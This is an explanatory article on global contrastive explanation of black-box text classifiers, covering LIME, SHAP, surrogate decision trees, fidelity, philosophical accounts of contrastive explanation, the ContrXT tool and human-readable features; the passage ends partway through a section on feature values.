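# Global contrastive explanation: explaining a black-box text classifier's overall behaviour through human-readable features

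## Explaining a text classifier from the outside

A text classifier is a program that gives a piece of text one label from a fixed list. A spam filter, for example, uses two labels. Other classifiers sort film reviews into positive and negative, or news stories into a handful of topics. Global contrastive explanation describes what such a program does across a large body of texts. It takes a few properties that a person can name and check, such as the length of a text or the number of joyful words in it, and looks for the ones that separate texts with one label from texts with another. The method belongs to explainable AI, the branch of machine learning research that tries to make the decisions of complex models understandable to people.

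### The classifier as a black box

Most text classifiers today are neural networks, built by either fine-tuning or prompting. Fine-tuning takes a language model that has already learned general patterns from a large store of text, adds a small output layer with one score per label, and trains it further on examples that people have labelled. Prompting sends a large chat model the text, the list of labels and an instruction to pick one. *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (Valdes Gonzalez, 2026) compared three fine-tuned models of the BERT family with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on four standard English datasets. The fine-tuned models were competitive on accuracy and often won, at a tenth to a hundredth of the cost and delay. Both chat models are now more than a year old, so the accuracy comparison may have changed. It also depends on the task. In *State of the Art in Text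 Classification for South Slavic Languages* (2025), prompted models mostly matched or beat a fine-tuned one on sentiment but tended to do worse on genre and topic.

DistilRoBERTa is a small and popular starting point for fine-tuning. It has six layers and 82 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), according to its model card, Hugging Face's *DistilRoBERTa base model*. It splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. RoBERTa, the larger model from which DistilRoBERTa descends, has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (Liu, Ott and colleagues, 2019, *RoBERTa*), compared with 30,000 for the original BERT. The network turns each token into a list of 768 numbers, mixes these lists layer by layer, and computes a score for every label. The label with the highest score is the classifier's prediction.

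Anyone can download the classifier's 82 million numbers, but reading them doesn't reveal why it labelled a particular comment "positive". People therefore call such a classifier a black box. A chat model behind a paid interface usually can't even be downloaded.

Some researchers still try to explain models by their internal parts. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) surveys work in which one language model writes descriptions of another's neurons and other components. Accurate descriptions are hard to produce. In an influential early study of GPT-2 XL, only about 1,000 of 307,200 neurons got a description that predicted their activity well (a score of at least 0.8 out of 1).

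Global contrastive explanation is *post hoc*, meaning that it begins after training and does not change the classifier. It is also *model-agnostic*, meaning that the investigator feeds in texts and records the outputs without using the classifier's parameters. The same procedure therefore works on a fine-tuned network, a prompted chat model or a set of hand-written rules, and can be used to compare them. Because all the evidence concerns behaviour, two classifiers that label every text alike will get the same explanation, however differently they work inside.

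### The label, right or wrong

An explanation of a text classifier f accounts for the label it predicts for a text X, written Ŷ = f(X), rather than the correct label, Y. People confuse the two because a good classifier makes them agree most of the time, but they differ when the classifier is wrong, and an explanation has to cover those cases too. The fullest worked example of global contrastive explanation comes from Robeer, Bex and colleagues, who studied a classifier of sentiment in Reddit comments in *Explaining Model Behavior with Global Causal Analysis* (2023). The classifier labelled 73.1% of 5,027 test comments correctly. For the other 1,350 or so, the explanation has to account for the wrong label it gave. Robeer and colleagues note in a footnote that their aim was to explain the model they had rather than to obtain a good one.

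The distinction matters even when a classifier is accurate. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it got 94% of the held-out posts right. Someone explaining Y would talk about belief and scripture. But when the researchers examined a single prediction, the words that influenced it included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have no connection with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, 99% of them in the atheism class. On a new collection of web pages about the two subjects, the classifier's accuracy was 57.3%, not far above the 50% expected from random guessing.

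### One text or many

One comment in the Reddit data is "You have a nice bro." Suppose the classifier labels it positive. A *local* explanation accounts for that one decision. It might attribute the label to the word "nice", but it need not hold for any other comment.

A *global* explanation explains the classifier's behaviour over a whole population of texts, here all 5,027 comments with their predicted labels. One possible explanation is that comments with more joyful words are more likely to be labelled "positive". This can hold for the set even if it fails for a particular comment. The word "nice" would not be enough to explain the label, since many comments labelled "positive" do not contain it.

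Koriche and Bounia (2026), in *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations*, make the relation between the two exact for one type of explanation. Choose a small set K of features. Take an input x, and draw another input z at random from those that have the same values as x on K. The local relevance of K is the probability that both get the same label:

P( f(z) = f(x) | z agrees with x on K )

The global relevance of K is the average of this quantity over inputs x drawn at random from the population. Their example is a program that approves loans. It turns down an applicant whose income is below its threshold, and for this person income alone settles the matter: nearly anyone with the same income would meet the same refusal. Across all applicants, income alone may do poorly, because the outcome for many of them depends on income and debt together. A good local explanation, then, does not become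 a good global one just by wider application. (The guarantees that Koriche and Bounia prove assume that features vary independently of one another. Features of text seldom do, since a comment with more sentences usually has more words as well.)

Philosophers and statisticians who write about causation call a claim about a single event "token-level" and a claim about a general relation "type-level". Robeer and colleagues match these terms to local and global explanation. "Local" and "global" are less ambiguous in language processing, where a token is a word or part of one and "token-level" naturally suggests an explanation that scores words.

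### Scoring the words of a single text

The two best-known local methods, LIME and SHAP, both give each word in a text a number.

LIME, which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced, deletes words and records what happens to the output. In the version that Lopardo and Garreau (2022), in *Comparing Feature Importance and Rule Extraction for Interpretability on Text Data*, describe, the program makes 1,000 copies of the text, removes a random selection of words from each copy, and runs them all through the classifier. It then fits a linear model g, which simply adds up one weight for each word still present. It chooses the weights so as to make this sum over the copies z as small as possible:

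Σ π(z) · ( f(z) − g(z) )²

Here f(z) is the classifier's output for the copy, typically the probability of the label being explained, and π(z) is larger for copies closer to the original. A cap on the number of words keeps the explanation short. Lopardo and Garreau tested LIME on classifiers whose rules they had written themselves. One of these labelled a review positive if it contained "good", or if it contained both "not" and "bad". For a review with all three words, LIME gave "good" the highest weight, "not" and "bad" smaller positive weights, and the remaining words weights close to zero. This is about as faithful as a list of weights can be, but it doesn't show that "not" and "bad" count only when they appear together.

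*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduces SHAP, which scores words using a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. The players are the words, and the winnings are the difference between the classifier's output for the text and a base value, its average output when none of the words are known. SHAP reveals the words one at a time, measures how much each changes the output, and averages each word's changes over every possible order. For example, suppose the text is "not bad", and the probability of "positive" is 0.5 at the base, 0.4 with only "not" known, 0.1 with only "bad" known, and 0.7 with both. "Not" contributes −0.1 if it comes first and +0.6 if it comes second, so its score is 0.25. "Bad" contributes −0.4 or +0.3, so its score is −0.05. The two scores add up to 0.2, the difference between 0.5 and 0.7. Lundberg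 and Lee proved that this is the only way to divide the total that has this property and two other reasonable ones. The number of subsets to evaluate grows quickly with the number of words (twenty different words have over a million), so a variant called Kernel SHAP samples some of them and estimates the scores with a weighted linear regression, much as LIME does but with different weights.

### Surrogates, fidelity and stability

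LIME's linear model is an example of a *surrogate*, a simple, readable model trained to reproduce a black box's predicted labels. LIME's surrogate only has to imitate the black box on texts close to the one being explained, while a global surrogate has to imitate it on all texts.

A small decision tree is the standard choice for explaining a classifier from the outside. An analyst might run 4,000 comments through the classifier, keep the labels it gives, Ŷ, and train a tree, which is a flow chart of yes-or-no questions, to predict Ŷ from a few properties of the comments. The tree might label a comment "positive" if it contains a joyful word, "negative" if it contains an angry word but no joyful one, and "neutral" otherwise. A person can apply these rules by hand. The analyst doesn't use the human annotators' labels, because the tree is trained to predict the classifier's labels.

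*Fidelity* is how well an explanation matches what the classifier does. For a surrogate that makes predictions, it can be measured as the percentage of texts on which the two agree. If a tree and the classifier agree on 800 of 1,000 fresh comments, the tree's fidelity is 80%, whether or not the labels are correct. This percentage can be misleadingly high when one label is common. If the classifier calls 700 of the comments neutral, a tree that always answers "neutral" scores 70%. Robeer and colleagues therefore use the F1 score, which combines the share of a label's cases that a model finds with the share of its predictions of that label that are right. A surrogate without decent fidelity does not explain the classifier. *ReasonX* (2026), which presents a tool for querying decision trees, accordingly treats the tool as model-agnostic only if the tree follows the black box closely enough.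 An explanation that is faithful near one text may also not be faithful overall. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that a feature can matter near one text and hardly at all overall, or the other way round.

*Stability* is how little an explanation changes when the analyst recomputes it on a different sample of texts. If a second batch of 4,000 comments produces a tree that opens with the number of sentences and no longer includes joyful words, the original tree was partly an accident of the sample, even if both trees have good fidelity. Robeer and colleagues mention that stability is usually tested by drawing subsamples of the data or making small changes to the inputs. Local methods can also be unstable. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) shows that LIME's output is itself uncertain, as one would expect of a procedure that starts from random deletions. Stability is worth little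 by itself, since the tree that always answers "neutral" is perfectly stable.

### Why a list of important words falls short

An obvious way to explain a classifier globally is to take a method that scores the words of one text, apply it to every text, and pool the results. Mor, Belinkov and Kimelfeld (2023) did this in *Accelerating the Global Aggregation of Local Explanations* for a classifier that detects spam among Amazon reviews of toys and games. They used Anchor, a method related to LIME that searches for words whose presence keeps the label the same while other words change. "Christmas" was among the words that pushed reviews most strongly towards "spam".

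Local scores are noisy, so pooling them by addition can give a high rank to a word as common as "the", which collects a little noise each time it occurs. Dividing by the number of occurrences favours rare words instead, and a word that appears once in the whole collection, and happens to matter there, gets the top score. Mor and colleagues reduce both distortions with a statistical model of the noise. They also make the computation up to thirty times faster. The released version of Anchor had needed almost two days for 10,000 documents.

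A better formula still assumes that a word has the same importance in every text. *ExSum* (Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah, 2022) measures how badly this assumption can fail. In one sentence, SHAP gave the word "memorable" a score of 0.48 towards positive sentiment, but only 3.1% of words even more positive than "memorable" scored at least as high. A range that covered 90% of these words had to run from −0.01 to 1, so it shows little more than that very positive words rarely count against a positive label. Function words such as "for" ought to score near zero, but over a third of them were more than 0.05 away from it. Context also mattered in *EMMM, Explain Me My Model! Explainable Machine Generated Text Detection in Dialogues* (2025), where separate word lists for different kinds of conversational move fitted the classifier's individual predictions better than one list for everything.

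Ribeiro and colleagues' program picks a few varied texts and shows each with its word scores, instead of giving a single list. In their experiment, this helped people with no training in machine learning choose the better of two classifiers. But people still have to generalise from the examples themselves, and the case of "memorable" is a reason to be cautious about that.

A ranking of words also leaves out properties of the whole text, such as its length, how hard it is to read or whether it is entirely in lower case, even though a classifier may respond to them. The vocabulary is also too large for people to reason about. Koriche and Bounia cite psychological research that people can handle four or five interacting variables, whereas a vocabulary can contain 50,000 pieces. The number of combinations grows quickly with each added feature: five yes-or-no features make 32 combinations, and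 ten make 1,024.

This is why it helps to use a small set of named features, each measured on every text, such as the number of sentences, the number of joyful words, or whether the text mentions a religion. Features need careful definition, but they can help narrow down what a word list leaves ambiguous. In the spam example, "Christmas" at the top of the list might reflect a response to the season, to talk of presents, or to the word alone. Once an analyst has measured "mentions a holiday" and "mentions a gift" on every review, they can check whether the spam label is associated with either feature in reviews that don't contain the word "Christmas".

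## What a contrast adds to a question about the whole classifier

A classifier with four labels gives the analyst a choice of comparisons, whereas a spam filter with two labels allows only one. Someone who asks why comments are labelled "positive" may want a comparison with the comments labelled "negative", with all the other comments, or with the labels that last year's version of the classifier gave. A feature that matters a great deal in one comparison can be irrelevant in another. Philosophers of science explained why this happens before anyone applied the idea to classifiers.

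### Why P rather than Q?

In *Making a Difference*, the philosopher Peter Lipton gives the example of a famine in India. A peasant there may attribute it to the drought, and a World Health Organization official to the government's failure to stock enough food. Both are right, since the drought explains why the famine happened this year rather than in other years, and the lack of reserves explains why it happened in India rather than in other countries. In the question "why P rather than Q?", P is the fact and Q is the *foil*, the alternative the questioner compares it with.

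Lipton requires an explanation of why P happened rather than Q to cite a difference between the two cases, namely a cause of P that has no corresponding event in the case of Q. Suppose Smith develops paresis, a late effect of syphilis, and Jones does not. Smith's syphilis explains why Smith rather than Jones developed paresis if Jones never had syphilis. If both had it, Smith's syphilis is still a cause of Smith's paresis but doesn't explain the contrast.

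The philosopher David Lewis had proposed a weaker test, which requires only a cause of P that would not have been a cause of Q. Lewis explained why he went to Monash University rather than Oxford in 1979 by citing an invitation from Monash. Lipton points out that if Oxford had also invited Lewis, the Monash invitation would still pass the test, because it would never have caused a trip to Oxford, but it would not explain why he chose one over the other. Similarly, a feature can cause a classifier to label a text "positive" without explaining why the label is "positive" rather than "negative", because the feature favours "negative" just as much.

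Lipton argues that "why P?" is too vague without a foil, because an event can fail to happen in so many ways. "Why did Johnson win the race?" is easier to answer when the alternative is that Christie won. A foil also holds fixed whatever the two cases have in common, including similarities the questioner doesn't know about. Lipton gives the example of a car that belches black smoke. Many causes of the smoke are also causes of the car's normal running, so removing one might just stop the engine. Asking why the car is smoking *rather than running normally* leads more directly to the fault.

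A 2019 survey of social science research on explanation, by the computer scientist Tim Miller, did much to bring these ideas into explainable AI. Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability*, take from it the finding that people's explanations are typically contrastive. Miller adds that contrast is useful in practice because the foil reveals what the questioner expected, and so what they have not understood, and because the answer can be shorter, leaving out everything that fact and foil share. In later work he also separates two situations that are easily confused because "rather than" can describe both. The foil may be an imagined alternative for the same case or a second real case that turned out differently.

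### From one text to a population

That distinction changes when the question moves from one text to many. Asking why the classifier labelled the comment "You have a nice bro." as "positive" rather than "negative" means comparing a real comment with an imagined version that would have been labelled "negative". A whole test set already contains thousands of real comments with each label, so the analyst can ask what the comments labelled "positive" have that those labelled "negative" lack, without imagining any.

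Lipton's account suits this second kind of question better. He concedes that it works smoothly only where there are two actual cases to compare, and a test set contains many. But the global version loses the clear-cut difference between two cases and has only a difference in rates. Smith either had syphilis or didn't, whereas joyful words will be more common under one label than another without being present in every text of the first and absent from every text of the second.

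A more serious loss is that the contrast no longer isolates a single cause. Lipton models his account on John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which compares two cases that are alike in every possible cause except one. Comments labelled "positive" and "negative" will differ in many ways, perhaps in length, subject and the forum they come from, and Lipton leaves open how to handle several differences together. A difference in rates therefore suggests what may drive the classifier, but the analyst needs a causal graph or an experiment with edited texts to find out whether it does.

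Four contrasts are possible at the level of a whole classifier:

| Contrast | Example of a question | What the analyst compares |
|---|---|---|
| One label against the rest | What sets "positive" comments apart from all others? | Texts with the label, and all the other texts |
| One label against one other | What separates "positive" from "negative"? | Texts with either label, ignoring the rest |
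| One feature value against another | How do the labels change if texts have an exclamation mark rather than none? | The classifier's output at two values of one feature |
| An older model against its retrained successor | What makes the new model answer "positive" where the old one did not? | The rules that describe each model's labels |

Robeer and colleagues use the one-versus-rest contrast. They recode the predicted label as 1 for the label of interest and 0 for all others, and repeat the analysis for each label. They do this because a feature may be more relevant to some labels than others. For example, the number of joyful words may help to identify "positive" comments but be of little use for "neutral" ones.

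The feature-value contrast differs from the other three because its foil is an alternative *cause*. Combining it with a contrast between labels produces a doubly contrastive question, which specifies both the difference to explain and the difference that is to explain it. For example, an analyst might ask how much an added exclamation mark shifts the balance between "positive" and "negative". Gijsbers (2018), in *Reconciling Contrastive and Non-contrastive Explanation*, suggests that doubly contrastive questions may be the only explanatory questions anyone can answer in full, since an ordinary contrastive question can lead to an endless list of relevant causes.

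### Exclamation marks under three labels

The choice between the first two contrasts can reverse a conclusion. In a hypothetical example, a classifier labels 1,000 texts "positive", 1,000 "negative" and 1,000 "neutral". Exclamation marks occur in 60% of the positive texts, 60% of the negative ones and 10% of the neutral ones.

If the analyst compares "positive" with the rest, exclamation marks appear in 60% of the "positive" texts and 35% of the others (700 of 2,000). Comparing "positive" with "negative" gives 60% for both, so exclamation marks separate these two labels from "neutral" but not from each other. The 25-percentage-point gap in the first comparison could therefore mislead the analyst into linking exclamation marks with "positive" in particular, although a one-versus-rest analysis of "negative" would produce the same gap.

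The arithmetic behind this is general. For a label P and any yes-or-no feature,

(rate in P) − (rate in the rest) = Σ w(Q) · [ (rate in P) − (rate in Q) ]

where the sum runs over the other labels Q, and w(Q) is the share of the remaining texts that have label Q. A one-versus-rest gap is therefore a weighted average of the gaps with each other label. Here it is half of 0 plus half of 50 points.

The weights come from the label frequencies, so the gap can change even if the rate within each label stays the same. If the collection had 3,000 neutral texts instead of 1,000, the rate in the rest would drop to 22.5% and the gap would grow to 37.5 points. In Robeer and colleagues' test set, the classifier labelled 3,095 comments as something other than "positive". Half of these were "neutral", about a third "negative" and the remainder "ambiguous". The contrast between "positive" and the rest therefore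 largely reflects the contrast between "positive" and "neutral".

Averaging the other labels can also hide a difference. Suppose question marks occur in 30% of positive texts, 50% of negative ones and 10% of neutral ones, and the labels are equally common. The average rate across negative and neutral texts is then 30%, so a one-versus-rest comparison for "positive" shows no difference, even though its rate differs from that of each other label by 20 percentage points.

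Hitchcock (1999), in *Contrastive Explanation and the Demons of Determinism*, argues that if we can explain outcomes that were not certain to happen, we can also explain why they happened rather than others. This is relevant here, because a handful of features makes a label more or less probable without settling it. On his account, a factor X bears on "why E rather than A?" when

P( E | X, and E or A ) ≠ P( E | E or A )

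This means setting aside every case that is neither E nor A and checking whether X still changes the probability of E. For "positive" against "negative", the probability of "positive" is 50% with an exclamation mark (600 of 1,200 texts) and 50% without one. For "positive" against "neutral", an exclamation mark raises the probability of "positive" from 50% to 86% (600 of 700 texts).

Elliott Sober, in *Contrastive Causal Explanation and the Explanatoriness of Deterministic and Probabilistic Hypotheses Theories*, objects that a factor can meet this condition without explaining anything. Suppose we ask why one of the 100 neutral texts with an exclamation mark is neutral rather than positive. The mark is relevant on Hitchcock's condition because it changes the probability of "neutral", but it lowers that probability from 50% to 14%. Sober therefore requires the explanation to describe causes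 and to give E a higher probability than A. Even if exclamation marks influence this classifier, they cannot explain "positive" rather than "negative", because a text with one is equally likely to be either (46% each). An analyst should report which label a feature favours as well as whether it makes a difference.

Jacovi and colleagues found a similar pattern in a real classifier. They studied a version of RoBERTa fine-tuned for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether a second sentence follows from a first (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). Such classifiers are known to lean on word overlap: if every content word of the second sentence also occurs in the first, they tend to answer "entailment". To find out which alternative the overlap counts against, Jacovi and colleagues erased the information about overlap from the network's internal representation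 of the text. They then measured the change in

p(fact) / ( p(fact) + p(foil) )

which is the share of probability that the predicted label has when only two labels are in play. With "neutral" as the foil, the effect was 0.433. With "contradiction" as the foil, it was 0.006. The classifier was using overlap to rule out "neutral" and hardly at all to choose between the other two labels.

In simple counts, by contrast, overlap appears to favour entailment over contradiction by about two to one: the classifier labelled 64% of the examples with full overlap "entailment", 29% "contradiction" and 6% "neutral". Some of that gap may come from other features that accompany overlap. The erasure test, however, removes only information that a linear model could read off, so it may miss ways in which an earlier layer used the overlap. It also requires access to the network's internals, which an external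 explanation does not need.

Research on images supports the same conclusion. *Contrastive Concept Importance* (Visser, Roberts and Hammer, 2026) divides the difference between an image classifier's scores for two labels among visual concepts. Some concepts affect both scores alike, some affect only one, and some raise one score while lowering the other. The method revealed behaviour specific to particular pairs of labels that the usual importance scores, calculated for one label at a time, did not capture.

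### Comparing a classifier with its successor

When an organisation retrains a classifier as new data comes in, its users may find that documents they expected under one label now appear under another. *Contrastive Explanations of Text Classifiers as a Service* (Malandri, Mercorio and colleagues, 2022) presents ContrXT, a program that describes how the classifier has changed. It needs only the texts from each period and the labels each classifier predicted for them, so it works on any pair of text classifiers with the same list of labels.

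ContrXT first trains a surrogate, normally a decision tree, for each classifier. It limits the tree's size so that people can read it, and looks for the tree with the highest fidelity within that limit. By default, each tree separates one label from all the others. The user can instead choose two labels to compare, and ContrXT then trains the trees only on texts with those labels.

The program then converts each tree into a *binary decision diagram*, a compact network of yes-or-no tests that ends in either 1 (the label applies) or 0 (it does not). Two trees can look different and still give the same answer for every text. Once the order of the tests is fixed, each set of answers has only one reduced diagram, so two such trees become the same diagram and the program doesn't count a rearrangement as a change.

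ContrXT then combines the diagrams. If f₁ is the rule for the old classifier and f₂ the rule for the new one, the additions and deletions are

added = (not f₁) and f₂

dropped = f₁ and (not f₂)

Suppose the old tree labels any post containing "keith" as "atheism", and the new tree gives that label to any post containing "bill". The added rule covers posts with "bill" but not "keith", and the dropped rule covers posts with "keith" but not "bill". Both trees give the same label to a post with both names, so neither rule covers it. The program also removes from each rule the words that only the other tree uses, which leaves "bill" as the addition and "keith" as the deletion.

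Finally, it groups rules that share words to avoid repetition, and presents them to the user in ready-made sentences. For each label, it reports what share of the changes are additions and what share are deletions. It can also retrieve texts that a given rule applies to and highlight the relevant words.

Malandri and colleagues ran ContrXT on the newsgroup collection from which Ribeiro and colleagues took their posts on Christianity and atheism. They found that, after retraining, a BERT classifier no longer used "keith" as a criterion for "atheism" but had started using "bill". Both were names of people who wrote the posts, so the classifier had replaced one accidental clue with another. Comparing accuracy alone would not have revealed this. Across the labels, the amount of change in the rules did not correlate with accuracy.

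ContrXT's value depends on how closely its surrogate decision trees match the classifiers. Malandri and colleagues tested six types of classifier and measured fidelity with an F1 score weighted by the frequency of each label. It was between 0.76 and 0.78 for the older models and between 0.78 and 0.83 for the newer ones, with BERT at the top of both ranges. The trees therefore miss a fair amount of what the classifiers do. An added rule might reflect a change in the classifier, a change in the texts on which the tree learned, or the ordinary instability of decision trees. One way to check would be to run ContrXT on two samples of texts labelled by the *same* classifier and count the rules it reports as added or dropped.

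They also asked 15 people, recruited online, to read the generated sentences and choose the statements that matched their meaning. The participants were right 89% of the time, and agreement among them was acceptable (0.7 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement). This tests whether the sentences are clear, but not whether they describe the classifiers correctly or help anyone decide to keep the older model.

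A second application, to classifiers that sort job advertisements by occupation, has a more obvious use. After retraining, the terms "data scientist" and "business analyst" counted towards the label "systems analyst", while "test analyst" no longer did. Economists who use such labels to track demand for occupations need to know this, because the number of advertisements labelled "systems analyst" could rise just because the classifier's criteria changed.

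### A definition in logic

ContrXT compares two rules for the same label. Geibinger, Jaakkola and colleagues (2025), in *Why this and not that?*, define a contrast between two *different* labels, for classifiers that can be written as logical formulas. Let φ be a formula that is true of exactly the inputs with label P, and ψ a formula that is true of exactly the inputs with label Q. The *global contrastive explanation problem* is to find three formulas θ, θ′ and χ such that

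θ ∧ χ ≡ φ ∧ ¬ψ

θ′ ∧ χ ≡ ¬φ ∧ ψ

Here ∧ means "and", ¬ means "not", and ≡ means that two formulas are true of the same inputs. The formula χ contains what the two labels have in common, θ contains what is distinctive of P, and θ′ what is distinctive of Q. The three together must mention features as few times as possible. If several solutions are equally short, the one with the longest χ wins, which moves as much as possible into the common part. (The "not ψ" and "not φ" follow Lipton in allowing for facts and foils that could both be true. They make no difference for a classifier that gives every text exactly one label.)

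Suppose a small text classifier labels a comment "ambiguous" if it contains a question mark. Otherwise, it labels the comment "positive" if it contains a joyful word and "negative" if it doesn't. In the contrast between "positive" and "negative", θ is "has a joyful word" and θ′ is "has no joyful word". The common background, χ, is "has no question mark", since both labels require it. A one-versus-rest explanation of "positive" would have to include the absence of a question mark, because it must also distinguish "positive" from "ambiguous".

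Geibinger and colleagues call a property that all inputs with either label share a *likeness*. A *strong contrast* holds for every input labelled P and for none labelled Q. A *weak contrast* holds for every input labelled P and fails for at least one labelled Q. They prove that θ as a whole is always a strong contrast. When the formulas are lists of conditions joined by "and", each condition in θ is at least a weak contrast and each condition in χ is a likeness. A user who wants only one difference can instead ask for a *minimal separator*, the shortest formula that is a strong contrast.

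They tried the definition on a decision tree that sorts irises into three species. Between versicolor and virginica, the common part was a petal longer than 2.45 cm. For petals up to 4.75 cm long, the difference was that versicolor petals were at most 1.65 cm wide and virginica petals were wider. Longer petals needed another test. In a similar experiment with types of glass, the best solution had no common part.

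This is the most exact account of a global contrast, but its exactness limits its use for text. In the example with exclamation marks, their presence is neither a contrast nor a likeness, because no label has them in all of its texts. No one has a short formula for a fine-tuned language model either, so an analyst would have to build a surrogate first, and the explanation would be exact only about the surrogate. Geibinger and colleagues also prove that the problem is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, and computer scientists generally believe such problems are harder than NP-complete ones. Roughly, a program has to search through short formulas and check each against all combinations of feature values. The trials in their paper used trees only three or four levels deep.

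The terminology can also mislead, because Bassan, Amir and Katz had earlier defined a "global contrastive reason" as a set of features that may cause a misclassification for any possible input. Their definition has no second label as a foil, and Geibinger and colleagues explicitly distinguish their own notion from it.

### Is recoding the label a contrast at all?

For a one-versus-rest analysis, the analyst replaces the column of predicted labels with a column of ones and zeros and then proceeds as before. A sceptic could fairly say that this only changes the target variable, since asking why a comment is positive already means asking why it is positive rather than not.

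Much of the philosophical literature supports the sceptic. Gijsbers argues that a contrast is useful because it limits which causes one has to consider, and that "p rather than not-p" sets no limit, so it is hardly a contrast. He cites David-Hillel Ruben, who called this longer wording "just a tedious pleonasm". Sober likewise holds that a question contrasting a statement with its negation is often not a definite question. Lipton argues for specific foils because of the same vagueness.

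A classifier, however, has a fixed list of labels. Johnson can fail to win a race in countless ways, but a comment in the Reddit data can fail to be "positive" in only three, and the analyst knows how many comments fall under each. "Not positive" is therefore a definite group of texts, though a mixed one. Recoding the labels as one against the rest can also add information. An analysis of all four labels at once may show that joyful words are associated with the label without showing which labels they go with, and separate analyses for each label can settle that. The gain is modest, and the sceptic is right that it comes from choosing a narrower target. The name "contrastive" would be misleading if readers took a feature of "positive against the rest" to be a feature of "positive against negative".

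The objection does not apply to a contrast between two labels, which changes the texts under study as well as the target. Gijsbers discusses Lipton's example of going to see the play *Jumpers* on a night when *Candide* was also on. Lipton's preference for contemporary plays explains why he saw *Jumpers* rather than *Candide*, but not why he went out at all. Similarly, joyful words might explain why a classifier calls comments "positive" rather than "negative", but not why it didn't call them "neutral". Gijsbers concludes that contrastive explanations are parts of a fuller explanation that would cover every alternative. A classifier with four labels has six pairs to cover. The newsgroup collection has 20 labels and 190 pairs, so an analyst would have to choose the pairs that matter to the people asking.

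Looking at only two labels also has drawbacks. It leaves fewer texts. Of the 5,027 comments in the Reddit test set, only 1,549 were labelled "negative" or "ambiguous". Sober also warns that someone who asks "why E rather than A?" need not assume that E and A were the only possibilities, and that a factor's relevance can change when a third possibility is included. For example, exclamation marks make no difference to the probability of "positive" among positive and negative texts, but across all three labels they raise it from 33% to 46%.

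Selecting texts by their label can create correlations between features. Suppose joyful words and angry words occur independently in the full collection, and the classifier calls a text "neutral" whenever it has neither. Once the analyst removes the neutral texts, every remaining text without a joyful word must contain an angry one, so the two features become strongly correlated. An analyst drawing a causal graph for a single pair of labels has to allow for this, or the graph may show a link between features that the selection produced.

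## What counts as a human-readable feature

Before comparing the rate of joyful words under two labels, someone has to decide what counts as a joyful word and how to find one. If either choice is poor, the explanation will be poor too, even if the comparison is careful.

### From tokens to named properties

A classifier computes its label from *low-level inputs*, X. For DistilRoBERTa, X is the sequence of tokens in a comment. A global explanation uses a few *high-level features*, Z, such as the number of sentences. Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser (2020), in *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning*, drew this distinction for classifiers of images, where X is the pixels of a photograph and Z might include the shape of a bird's wings. They assume that

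Ŷ = f(X)

Zᵢ = hᵢ(X, νᵢ)

Ŷ ≈ g(Z₁, …, Zₛ, ε)

Here f is the classifier, and its label depends only on the input X. Each feature Zᵢ is a function hᵢ of the same input, with some noise νᵢ, such as an annotator's mistake. The function g is simpler than f and approximates it using only the features, and ε accounts for whatever they leave out. An analyst usually measures only some of the s features. An unmeasured feature can be a confounder, meaning that it influences both a measured feature and the label and so makes them correlate.

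Named features can distinguish between properties found in the same part of the input. When Sani and colleagues ran LIME and SHAP on a bird classifier, both methods highlighted parts of the bird, but a highlighted wing doesn't show whether the classifier responded to the wing's shape or its pattern. Highlighted words, such as "Christmas" in the spam reviews, are ambiguous in the same way.

### Understandable, and open to change

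Sani and colleagues want features that are "human-understandable and potentially manipulable". Researchers often leave the first of these terms vague. Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues (2022), in *The Need for Interpretable Features*, reviewed 106 papers that mention interpretable features and found that only 30 defined them. They propose a finer vocabulary, based on their work with social workers, doctors and other users of machine learning. They had tables of data in mind rather than text, but several of their distinctions carry over:

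- A *readable* feature has a name in ordinary vocabulary, unlike "x12".
- A *human-worded* feature has the most natural name. Social workers preferred "the child has no siblings" to "the child has siblings: FALSE".
- An *understandable* feature is a real-world quantity that users can reason about. Age usually qualifies, and the logarithm of humidity doesn't.
- A *simulatable* feature is one that a user could recompute from the raw data. "Yearly miles travelled" fails, because it could be a total, an average or a trend.

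The last property is the most useful for explaining a text classifier. Two people with the same text and definition should arrive at the same value, or close to it. They will agree on "number of characters", but probably not on "tone".

Zytek and colleagues also list *meaningful* features, which users have reason to believe are related to the outcome. People who act on a model's predictions often want these, but an analyst looking for faults should not insist on them. Discovering that the word "Posting" influenced the newsgroup classifier was worthwhile because the word has nothing to do with atheism.

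The requirement that features be manipulable comes from the philosopher James Woodward's theory of causal explanation. In this theory, one variable helps to explain another if some intervention on the first would change the second. Sani and colleagues give the example of a Google tool that gave the label "gun" to a photograph of a dark-skinned hand holding a thermometer. When someone edited the skin to a light beige, the label changed to "monocular". The edit was informative because a person can change skin colour in a picture.

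Every feature has to be understandable, but it only has to be manipulable if the analyst wants to claim that it affects the classifier's output. A purely descriptive statement, such as "Comments labelled 'positive' contain more joyful words", is true or false whether or not anyone could change the number of joyful words.

Most properties of a text are easy to change by editing it, but there may be many ways to make the same change. Someone can add a joyful word to a comment by inserting "happy" or "birthday", and the classifier may react differently to each. The effect of adding one joyful word is therefore an average over possible edits, and it depends on which edits the analyst makes.

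### How features get their values

Robeer and colleagues describe each Reddit comment with 24 features. One of these, the forum (or "subreddit") in which the comment appeared, is a *recorded fact*. Recorded facts contain few errors, but analysts often simplify them. Robeer and colleagues kept the ten most common forums and merged the rest into "other", which groups forums that may have nothing in common.

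*Surface counts* include the number of characters, words and sentences. Character counts are exact, but sentence counts rely on a program that estimates where each sentence ends, and Reddit users often leave out full stops. Word counts can also be confusing because Robeer and colleagues use "tokens" to mean whole words and punctuation marks, not the pieces of words that the classifier takes as input.

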